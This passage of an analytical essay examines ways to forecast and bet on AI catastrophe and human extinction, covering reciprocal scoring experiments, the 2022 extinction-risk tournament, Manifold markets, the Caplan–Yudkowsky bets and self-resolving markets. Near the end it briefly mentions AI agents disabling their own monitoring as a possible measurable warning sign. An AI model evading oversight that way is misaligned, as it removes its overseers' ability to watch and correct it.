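Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, after excluding 195 who had rushed, failed attention checks or given impossible answers. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the S&P 500 share index and the number of earthquakes worldwide. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and also recruited 17 superforecasters. Everyone received a flat payment, and five people in each group could win $100.

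The error scores below measure each forecast's squared distance from the true value. A score of zero is the average error in the unscored group, and one unit is that group's standard deviation. Lower scores are better. The medians are all below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised the average.

| Group | People | How to win $100 | Median error, best guess | Median error, whole range | Median time |
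|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored by outcome | 423 | Be close to the true value | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Be close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Be close to the true value | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring improved people's best guesses as much as scoring by outcome did, and both clearly beat no scoring. When the researchers scored five points across each person's range of possible values, reciprocal scoring produced only about two thirds of the improvement that scoring by outcome did, a statistically significant shortfall. This matters for forecasts of catastrophes, which concern the far end of a range.

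Unlike a question about 2100, the experiment was also tied to real outcomes, because the participants were predicting superforecasters, who were themselves competing to predict the true values. The participants may not have known this, since the instructions said that the superforecasters' scores depended on matching each other. The researchers also told the participants that superforecasters were known to be very accurate and gave them a link to past data for each question, so anyone looking for a number to agree on had a sensible place to start. Two groups predicting each other's views on extinction have no such data, and neither is competing to match an outcome.

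### Agreement on pandemic policies

The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records to predict American deaths from Covid-19. They also asked how many people would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Most of these answers could never be checked, because the policies were hypothetical. Over two weeks, team members worked alone for four days and then shared their research within their team.

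The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement). A combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with a median estimate of 48,000 lives saved. A $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last, with a median estimate of zero.

Despite their agreement, the forecasters underestimated deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and they thought there was only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Later studies of the policies also found little benefit from contact tracing or from banning only large gatherings, but several found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the most effective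 single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones.

After the study, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey, and seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. All seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they knew something the other team didn't. The seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by an average of only 15%. But the question was new, and there were no established camps whose opinions they could look up.

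### What honesty costs

Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe but expects the other group's median to be 2%. Under the squared-distance rule, the forecaster would expect a penalty of (0.08 − 0.02)², or 0.0036, for honestly reporting 8% and none for reporting 2%. The penalty is small, but the forecaster could easily lose a prize because of it in a contest that pays only the closest few entrants.

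*Better scoring rules* (Sempere, 2022) makes the same complaint, comparing reciprocal scoring to a Keynesian beauty contest. Keynes imagined a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a set of photographs and win by agreeing with the other readers, so a sensible entrant ignores their own taste and tries to guess everyone else's.

Karger and colleagues' reply begins with the fact that forecasters also want to be right. In their model, a forecaster who reports *f* loses

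*α*(*f* − *θ*)² + *π*(*f* − *m*)²,

plus the cost of the effort. Here *θ* is the truth, *m* is the average of the other forecasts, *α* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. The best report is an average of the forecaster's own belief, with weight *α*, and the forecast they expect from the others, with weight *π*. If the two weights are equal, the forecaster in the example reports 5%.

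The model itself has no such conflict. Each forecaster's evidence is as likely to be too high as too low, and it is their only guide to what the others think. Someone whose evidence points to 8% therefore expects the others to average 8%, and loses nothing by reporting that figure. A bigger prize then only encourages more research.

The conflict appears when people know that others disagree with them, and it can persist after the disagreement is gone. Suppose the last published median was 2%, and everyone in both groups then privately concludes from new evidence that the chance is 8%. If they all expect the others to repeat the last published median, they would report the following over three successive rounds.

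| Weight on truth : weight on prize | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 5% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| 1 : 3 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 1 : 9 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Prize only | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, every forecaster believes 8% and the published forecast never moves.

Defenders of the method can answer that forecasters who can't talk to the other group, and don't know who is in it, can't tailor their answers to its members. Karger and colleagues argue that if forecasters also know the other group's members have strong records, they will no longer gain by assuming those members are biased. Someone who reached 8% through careful research should expect other careful people to reach the same figure.

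This is convincing for a new question, such as how many lives a vaccine prize would save. But uncertainty about the opponents does not by itself reduce the extra penalty for honesty. If the forecaster thinks the other median is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the expected penalty is 0.0037 for reporting 8% and 0.0001 for reporting 2%. The difference is still 0.0036. Anonymity helps only if it brings the expected median closer to the forecaster's own belief. It may not do that for AI extinction, because forecasters know roughly what superforecasters as a group think, whoever is on the other team. They can also look up the numbers now that the institute has published the XPT's results.

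### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 172 questions, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who worked the minimum hours for 16 weeks would have earned at least $42 an hour. Ten people who filled in the application form also won $2,000 each in a draw that gave better odds to those with more accurate forecasts, much like the lotteries Witkowski and colleagues recommend.

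The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams that wrote up the main arguments on each question. Several months passed before the superforecasters and experts began to exchange arguments. The organisers wanted people to persuade others "in the right direction". Since nobody could know the right direction for a question about 2100, the institute gave bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

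The institute scored forecasts for dates up to 2030 against actual outcomes and later ones by reciprocal scoring. Hadshar, writing with the institute, explains that on the later questions participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Someone who believed 8% and expected a median of 2% could therefore report both numbers honestly without a penalty.

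However, the arrangement also removed the reward for accurately forecasting the risks themselves. The score depended only on the predictions about other people, so it rewarded research into AI risk only if that research helped someone guess what others would say. For their forecasts of the risks, participants had little incentive beyond their own interest and the bonuses for good explanations. Hadshar's description of the XPT's forecasts as incentivised, in contrast to ordinary expert surveys, is therefore accurate mainly for the predictions of other people's views.

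The institute can score forecasts of extinction by 2030 against the outcome, but this favours a forecast of zero, as it does for any extinction question.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The table shows the median forecasts. As in LEAP, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The last two rows cover the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

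| Group | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Top-scoring AI experts (5 people) | 0.5% | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

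The experts' forecast of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The makeup of the two groups may explain part of the gap. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world just as profoundly. Superforecasters who answered raised their median forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

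People with better reciprocal scores gave lower forecasts in both groups. If the ability to predict other forecasters reflects good judgement in general, this is a reason to trust the lower forecasts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may instead have scored well because they already knew what their colleagues thought, since they are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. They scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

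People's tendency to assume that others think as they do could have a similar effect. An expert who privately put the risk at 0.3% and assumed that others did too would have predicted the superforecasters almost perfectly, without any special knowledge of AI. The top-scoring experts' median of 0.24% fits this explanation, but with only five people, it fits many other explanations too.

### Months of debate, little movement

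Morris, also writing with the institute, reports that the two sides were nearly as far apart at the end as at the beginning on the questions where they disagreed most, including whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers had expected debate to bring them together. Few people changed their minds on any subject, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others.

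Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format, among other things. One said he had waited over a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. He described his team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and had once spent 90 minutes on one initial forecast. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and had wanted to arrange calls. By one commenter's account, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left far fewer experts to argue with.

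Anonymity makes collusion harder, as reciprocal scoring requires, but it may also have made it harder for participants to judge whether to trust an opponent's argument. The institute asked separately for each person's own forecast, so nobody needed to change it to win a prize for predicting the other side. If the XPT had used the original method, in which one number serves both purposes, the forecasts might have converged without anyone changing their mind. The lasting gap at least suggests that participants reported what they believed.

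The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about the risk from AI. It reports that the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute asked both groups to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. The XPT had lacked such questions. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of its short-term questions, so the answers to those questions could not favour either side's view of 2100.

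### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups' accuracy and found nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

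Neither group did well on AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
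| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though still too little. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

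Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the medians beat the trend formula.

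The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of any of the risks by 2100, so the most accurate people were about as worried as the rest.

This casts doubt on the low forecasts of people with high reciprocal scores. Reciprocal scores do seem to identify skilled forecasters when the outcomes are known. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that such methods identify them almost as well as scoring by results does. But if high reciprocal scorers in the XPT were less worried because they were more skilled, people who were accurate on the resolved questions should have been less worried too, and they weren't. Familiarity with other forecasters' opinions is probably a better explanation. Still, 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, so a weak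 relationship between accuracy and worry could easily go unnoticed.

### Why extinction is different

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores based on other people's forecasts a silver standard and scores based on actual outcomes the gold standard. They would pair every long-term question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get feedback within days. But they would trust the reciprocal scores only when these demonstrably reduce noise or bias in the forecasts, or help to predict outcomes that people can check. The 2021 experiment met the last condition for forecasts of oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead, but nobody can run the same test on forecasts of extinction.

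Waiting longer will hardly help show which group forecast better, because both consider humanity's survival very likely. Survival to 2030 would favour a forecast of 0.0001% over one of 0.02% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002 to 1. Even survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1.

Reciprocal scoring can't detect mistakes that everybody makes, either. According to a commenter on the announcement, people in the institute's survey of the public gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower when they stated the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible. But if a question's wording did shift everyone's forecasts, participants would predict each other just as well and receive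 the same scores.

The reward for accuracy is also weaker when probabilities are small, as it is under the Brier score. Someone who predicts a median of 0.1% receives a penalty of less than 0.00001 if the median is actually 0.38%, almost four times as high. One of the ten challenges that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock list is choosing a scoring rule that encourages forecasters to make such fine distinctions.

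The organiser's choice of group may matter more than the formula. Hadshar compared the XPT with other sources and reported that Metaculus users gave a 1.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A forecaster who wants to match them should answer 1.9%, but one who wants to match the XPT's superforecasters should answer 0.38%, and one who wants to match its AI experts should answer 3%. The organiser can't pick the group with the best record, as they could for oil prices, because no group has a record on AI extinction. The 2021 method would have favoured the XPT's superforecasters for their past accuracy, but their forecasts of AI benchmarks were less accurate than the experts' forecasts.

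Karger and colleagues mention a way to avoid choosing one group. In a study of American views on China, Scoblic and colleagues distinguished four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict what each school would say. The XPT similarly asked participants to predict superforecasters' and experts' forecasts separately. This can show who understands both groups, but a person who predicts 0.38% for one group and 3% for the other still has to decide which is closer to the truth.

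## Bets on human extinction and markets that settle without an outcome

Unlike reciprocal scoring, a bet doesn't require choosing a group to predict, but someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. One workaround is to pay the pessimist in advance, which turns the bet into a loan. The other is to pay traders according to a later forecast instead of the event, which rewards honesty only under assumptions that probably don't hold for extinction.

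### Why nobody profits from "yes"

Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity is extinct by a certain date. A trader who correctly buys "yes" won't be alive to collect, while "no" pays whenever the trader is alive to spend the money.

Let *y* be the price of "yes", *T* the number of years until the date and *r* the yearly return available elsewhere. A "no" share costs 1 − *y* and pays 1 if humanity survives. If humanity doesn't survive, the trader loses nothing by having bet, because cash would have been worthless too. The trader should therefore buy "no" whenever

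*y* > 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

This formula does not include the chance of extinction, so someone who is 90% sure of extinction should make the same trade as someone who is sure of survival. With a 5% annual return, the threshold is 22 cents five years before the date, 5 cents one year before and 0.4 cents a month before. The price of "yes" should therefore fall to zero as the date approaches, whatever traders believe. Until then, it can stay anywhere below the threshold because traders' capital is locked up.

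Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares a bet on human extinction to a manager asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promising to pay for the answer after the quarter ends. The employee will be paid only if the firm survives, and so does best by answering zero.

### Manifold's extinction markets

Manifold's users trade such contracts anyway. In June 2026, Accrue listed a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders and a price of 14%. A trader who bought "no" at 86 would gain 16% over more than 73 years, or about 0.2% a year, so hardly anyone has a financial reason to correct the price.

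*Probability of AI caused disaster* collected prices from several similar markets, apparently in early 2025. Traders gave AI a 12–13% chance of wiping out humanity before 2060, and about the same chance of doing so before 2080, 2100 and 2150. The post concludes that traders don't expect extinction between 2060 and 2150. But nobody may have found it worthwhile to correct any of the four prices.

Some prices are also inconsistent with each other. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* covers extinction from any cause, yet it was at one point priced lower than a market on extinction from AI alone. Suppose the prices were 4% and 6%. A trader could buy "yes" in the first market and "no" in the second for a total of 98, and collect 100 if humanity survived. Buying only the "no" share costs 94 and pays the same 100. Traders who want a profit will therefore bet "no" in both markets, which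 lowers both prices, instead of buying "yes" in the first, and the inconsistency can remain.

The user jack, who commented on the any-cause market and explained its rules, warned that incentives, normally the great strength of prediction markets, become a weakness when the question is human extinction. He saw one way a "yes" bet could pay out. The rules count only biological humans, so if everyone had become a digital copy, the copies could collect their winnings. Other users have given similar warnings. Scrooge McDuck writes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", in which people with more play money have more influence.

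Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction from AI very likely, designed a market to avoid the problem. Traders bet on whether extinction will happen before 2030, but Manifold will cancel the market in 2027 and return everyone's mana. Until then, someone who buys "yes" can sell at a higher price if other traders become more worried. The market's price was 13% when Martin Randall's ordinary market on the same question was at 5%.

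The gap may exist because his market removes the bias towards "no", or because Yudkowsky's readers are more likely to find it. Either way, its traders are betting on each other's opinions, because the settlement will not depend on any fact about AI. Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed* is about the causes of survival instead. Traders could collect on any of its answers, but the answers do not give a probability of extinction.

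### Paying the pessimist first

In the best-known bet on extinction, the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI, meaning AI outside human control and hostile or indifferent to human values, ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are living on the Earth's surface on that date, even if a catastrophe has killed 99% of people. He would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he could not collect however it ended.

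Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world in time and *r* the yearly return, after inflation, that Yudkowsky could earn or would demand for waiting. In today's money, he expects the repayment to cost him

200 × (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)¹³.

He gains if this is less than $100, so *p* must be above 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2. The table gives this break-even risk and the figure for a similar four-year bet.

| Real yearly return | Break-even risk, 13-year bet | Break-even risk, 4-year bet |
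|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Borrower gains at any risk | 27% |

A patient person would accept the bet only if they thought extinction more likely than not, while someone who demands a 5% annual return would accept it at a 7% risk. The terms therefore reflect the bettor's patience as much as their belief. Caplan called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

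Yudkowsky also warned against reading much into his side of the bet. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on a match between the AI system AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol and on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. He proposed the bet partly as a joke, so that Caplan's luck would help humanity survive.

A commenter on Caplan's post described an older bet with Yudkowsky. The commenter paid $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky if the chance of both is below 1%. He might think the chance is that low because he expects such an AI to kill everyone, or because he doubts that anyone will build it, so the odds alone don't show how dangerous he thinks it would be.

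### Later bets and the risk of default

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Caplan considers this a much better deal for himself because he doubles his money in less than four years instead of 13. The shorter period also makes Colbourn's acceptance more informative, because the break-even risk ranges from 39% to 50% for returns between 0% and 5%, compared with 6% to 50% in the first bet.

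Even so, a borrower may have other reasons to accept. In 2024 Colbourn made a larger bet, in which the other side gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI. He must pay back twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if he or an heir is alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn thought the money would do far more good in 2024 than later, and he wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. Both motives could make the bet attractive to someone whose estimate of the risk was below the break-even figure.

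A lender who thinks extinction very unlikely worries mainly about default. If *d* is the chance that the borrower doesn't repay despite surviving, the 2017 bet is worthwhile for Caplan only if

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) > (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

At a 5% return, a 6% default risk would be enough to make him lose on average, even with no risk of extinction. One commenter thought AI and interest rates mattered less than whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness may depend on his fear of AI, presumably because someone who becomes more certain of extinction has less reason to save.

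Requiring Yudkowsky to lock away $200 to guarantee repayment would defeat the purpose, because the bet would then leave him with $100 less to spend before 2030. It gives him extra money only if the lender trusts him to find the repayment later. This need for trust makes large bets between strangers difficult, and small bets between well-known people are weak evidence of what either side believes.

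Caplan argues that people who expect doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to do this. In response to a similar argument from the economist Tyler Cowen, Scrooge McDuck writes that large debts are generally a bad idea even for people who expect AI to arrive soon, because they would be much worse off if the world survived. Interest also makes borrowing less attractive. A four-year loan at 10% above inflation means repaying $146 for every $100 borrowed, so a person who is otherwise indifferent between spending now and later gains from it only if they put the risk of extinction above 32%. Failing to borrow is therefore good evidence that someone isn't nearly certain of doom by 2030, but they could still believe the risk is 10%.

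### A market that settles on its last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay everyone within weeks, whatever the question's horizon. The market adapts Hanson's rule, which rewards each trader for improving on the previous forecast, but measures improvement against the last trader's forecast instead of the outcome.

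1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know and replaces the current forecast with their own.
2. After every forecast, a random draw closes the market with a small probability.
3. The last *k* traders receive a flat fee.
4. Every other trader receives a payment based on the final forecast, *r*. Someone who moved the forecast from *q* to *q*′ receives *b* × [*r* ln(*q*′/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*))].

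The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the size of the payments. Suppose *b* is $1,000 and a trader raises the forecast of extinction from 5% to 10%. The trader earns $36 if the final forecast is 12% and $21 if it is 10%, but loses $17 if it is 5%. Under Hanson's original rule, the same trader would lose $54 if humanity survived. If humanity went extinct, the trader would be owed $693 but would be dead and unable to collect it.

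The last trader's forecast is a sensible substitute for the truth because that trader has seen everyone else's. But earlier traders know the last trader will read their forecasts. A trader scores better when their forecast and the last one are both near 0% or both near 100% than when both are near 50%, so they may exaggerate to push the final forecast towards certainty. Exaggerating has little effect if many later traders bring evidence of their own. Traders near the end have too few people after them to limit the effect in this way, so they receive a flat fee.

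The random draw keeps traders from knowing whether they are near the end. A sponsor who wants about 50 scored traders and needs *k* = 20 would close the market with probability 1/70 after each forecast. The market would have 70 traders on average, and each trader would have about a 25% chance of being among the last 20.

The design also discourages laziness, because if everyone repeats the current forecast, they earn only the flat fees. Under reciprocal scoring, by contrast, two groups can win the full reward by agreeing on a thoughtless answer. Traders in the market could still agree in advance to move it to some other number, but only the first to move it would profit.

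### Where the assumptions fail

Srinivasan and colleagues prove under five assumptions that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning each trader does best by being honest if they expect everyone else to be.

- Traders are fully rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this about each other.
- They start from the same beliefs, so they would agree if they had the same evidence.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so later traders can work out what earlier ones knew.
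- Once the true answer is fixed, one trader's evidence reveals nothing about another's.
- Every trader's evidence has at least some minimum value, and nobody's is overwhelming.

The second assumption is hard to accept for extinction. Months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament barely changed either side's forecasts, and in the later study of strong disagreement, the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

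Suppose these two groups trade in a self-resolving market and neither learns anything from the other. If the last trader is equally likely to come from either group, the expected final forecast is about 10%. Every scored trader then does best by reporting 10%, even though nobody believes it. The last trader, who receives a flat fee, might report honestly, and the final forecast would then be 20% or 0.12%, depending on that trader's group. Averaging several late forecasts, as the paper suggests for other reasons, would reduce the role of chance, but the result would depend on how many people from each group took part.

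The evidence is not independent either, because most people who forecast extinction have read the same arguments and seen the same model releases. A hundred traders persuaded by the same essay add little more information than one would, but their trades move the price as if they were a hundred separate sources.

The last assumption determines how many traders the market needs. If a trader has *k* independent traders after them, the gap between their own belief and what they expect the last trader to report is at most

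¼ × [(1 − *η*)/*η* − *η*/(1 − *η*)] × (1 − *δ*)^*k*.

Here *η* is the lowest probability of any piece of evidence, whichever answer is true, and *δ* measures how well the least informative trader's evidence distinguishes the two answers. A related formula in the paper gives a *k* large enough to guarantee honesty, though a smaller *k* might be enough.

If every trader has a clue that points to the right answer 60% of the time, six later traders are enough. Evidence about extinction is probably weaker and rarer. Suppose 10% of traders would notice a warning sign if AI were going to cause extinction, and 5% would notice one even if it weren't. The formula then requires about 1,860 later traders, more than twice the total number of traders in Manifold's market on extinction before 2100.

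A sponsor could instead appoint trusted people as the last *k* traders, so that earlier traders would expect an honest final forecast. But the sponsor would have to decide whom to trust about extinction, a problem that reciprocal scoring also failed to solve.

Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market on real people and called such tests the most important next step. The evidence on related methods is mixed. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 of them, describes a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on forecasting unlikely events. Scoring people against a combined forecast made them more accurate than giving them no reward, by about as much as the Brier score did. In a study of film revenues, however, people forecast much better when the organisers compared their answers with the true results, although the questions also differed. Lehmann concludes that it is too early to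 recommend any of these methods for practical use, largely because people can't respond to a reward they don't understand. A self-resolving market is easier to explain than most, since a "yes" share pays the final forecast in cents.

### Settling up before 2050

Zhang and colleagues' Save 2050 proposal instead borrows from futures markets, where people trade contracts for later delivery. Futures traders settle their gains and losses every day at the current price and can sell their positions at any time. Under the proposal, someone who bought a claim about 2050 at 5 cents could collect 3 cents the day its price rose to 8, without waiting for 2050. AI models would first turn vague predictions into claims with dates, measurements and sources.

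Zhang and colleagues recognise a serious weakness in this plan, which is that noise or changes of mood could move the price of a claim about 2050 for years. The price of an oil future must match the price of actual oil on the delivery date, so traders who know the oil market can profit from correcting it. A claim about 2050 has no similar check during the 2020s. They would add scores based on other people's forecasts as an "artificial anchor", but they list the limits of such incentives among their open problems.

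In a bet on human extinction, even the final payoff can't tie the price to the probability of extinction, because whoever holds "yes" on the last day can't collect. Nobody should therefore pay for "yes" the day before, and by the same reasoning nobody should pay for it earlier unless they expect to resell it to a less careful buyer. Daily settlement would reward traders for predicting waves of fear, as Yudkowsky's cancelled market does.

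Interim scores would be more useful if they were based on facts, such as how often AI agents disable their own monitoring. Forecasters would then have a reason to study the danger, though someone would still have to decide how much each fact should change the forecast of extinction. The proposal's first phase covers easier subjects, such as climate events and technology trends. Zhang and colleagues expect to wait at least five years before running long-range contracts.

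### Betting on smaller disasters

Traders can collect winnings from bets on disasters that most people survive. Scrooge McDuck created a series of Manifold markets on how many people AI will kill before 2029, hoping to draw a curve from small disasters to large ones. In many fields, disasters follow a power law, under which the chance of at least *N* deaths is proportional to *N* raised to a negative power, −*a*. If AI disasters also followed a power law, prices in the markets on smaller disasters would help estimate the chance of the largest.

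The result depends heavily on *a*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills at least a million people. The world's population is about 8,000 times as large, so the chance of extinction would be about 0.1% if *a* is 0.5 and about 0.001% if *a* is 1. Some pessimists reject the curve because they expect AI to go straight from minor accidents to killing everyone. McDuck doubts they have good enough evidence for such a jump, but years without a serious AI disaster wouldn't prove them wrong.

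The markets are too small to provide a reliable curve. When *Probability of AI caused disaster* recorded the prices, traders gave AI a 55% chance of killing at least 1,000 people and a 56% chance of killing at least 10,000, which is impossible because the first outcome includes the second. Both markets had fewer than 15 traders. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, a market on a million deaths, had eight traders, who gave a 3% chance of it happening before 2030 and a 22% chance of it not happening this century.

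Smaller disasters also lead to arguments over what AI caused. A user asked McDuck whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus. McDuck hadn't decided, and said it would depend on things such as how obvious the human error was. Under the other post, a commenter asked about the roughly $1 trillion fall in technology shares after an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular. The rules of two markets on AI disasters didn't clearly exclude the fall, although whoever wrote them presumably had more direct harm in mind.

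Even when the trader survives, the money may be worth less after a disaster. Let *k* now be the value of a dollar to the trader after the disaster, compared with a dollar if it doesn't happen. Ignoring interest, a trader who puts the chance of the disaster at *p* should pay

*pk*/(*pk* + 1 − *p*)

for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. The table gives the price for a 10% risk.

| Value of a dollar after the disaster (*k*) | Price the trader should pay |
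|---|---|
| 0 (extinction) | 0 cents |
| 0.1 | 1.1 cents |
| 0.5 | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents |
| 2 | 18.2 cents |

Money can also be worth more after a disaster. Someone who would lose their job and home, for example, would pay extra for the contract as insurance. The same forecast can therefore lead to very different prices. An Australian commenter under *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* had considered betting on nuclear war because they expected Australia's government to survive one better than most, but the contracts pay in US dollars, and the dollar might not survive the war.

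Bets on drastic economic change have a similar problem. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044, for better or worse. Karnofsky wins, for example, if world output reaches at least four times an earlier level. He will probably be alive to collect, but $5,000 may mean little to him after an enormous boom and buy little after a collapse. Caplan also judges whether the conditions were plausibly met, so Karnofsky has to trust him to rule against himself.

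### What US law allows

US law allows some contracts on death or disaster. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission can block an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity. The commission can add similar activities to the list. In 2011 it adopted a regulation that prohibits exchanges from listing contracts on any of the five named activities. The list does not include disease, accidents or natural disasters, and Kalshi listed Covid contracts in 2021. Zhang and colleagues note that regulators have begun work on new rules for event contracts, so the current rules may change.

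Exchanges outside the commission's supervision have gone further. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, Polymarket, which did not then accept American customers, listed contracts on how far the fires would spread. It also listed contracts on Nicolás Maduro's fall from power, which are the subject of the insider-trading case against Gannon Van Dyke. The best-known withdrawal was of a planned market on political events in the Middle East, which Hanson had helped design. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2003, the day after two senators condemned it as a way to bet on terrorism.

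The restrictions exist partly because someone who would profit from an attack may help cause it. An extinction contract would give nobody that motive, but an American exchange would still struggle to list one, because it has to name a reliable source for the result and nobody would be left to report a "yes". An exchange could name a source for a cash contract on a million deaths from AI, but it would probably have to exclude deaths from war and terrorism. Traders could then bet on an accident with an AI system, but not on terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.

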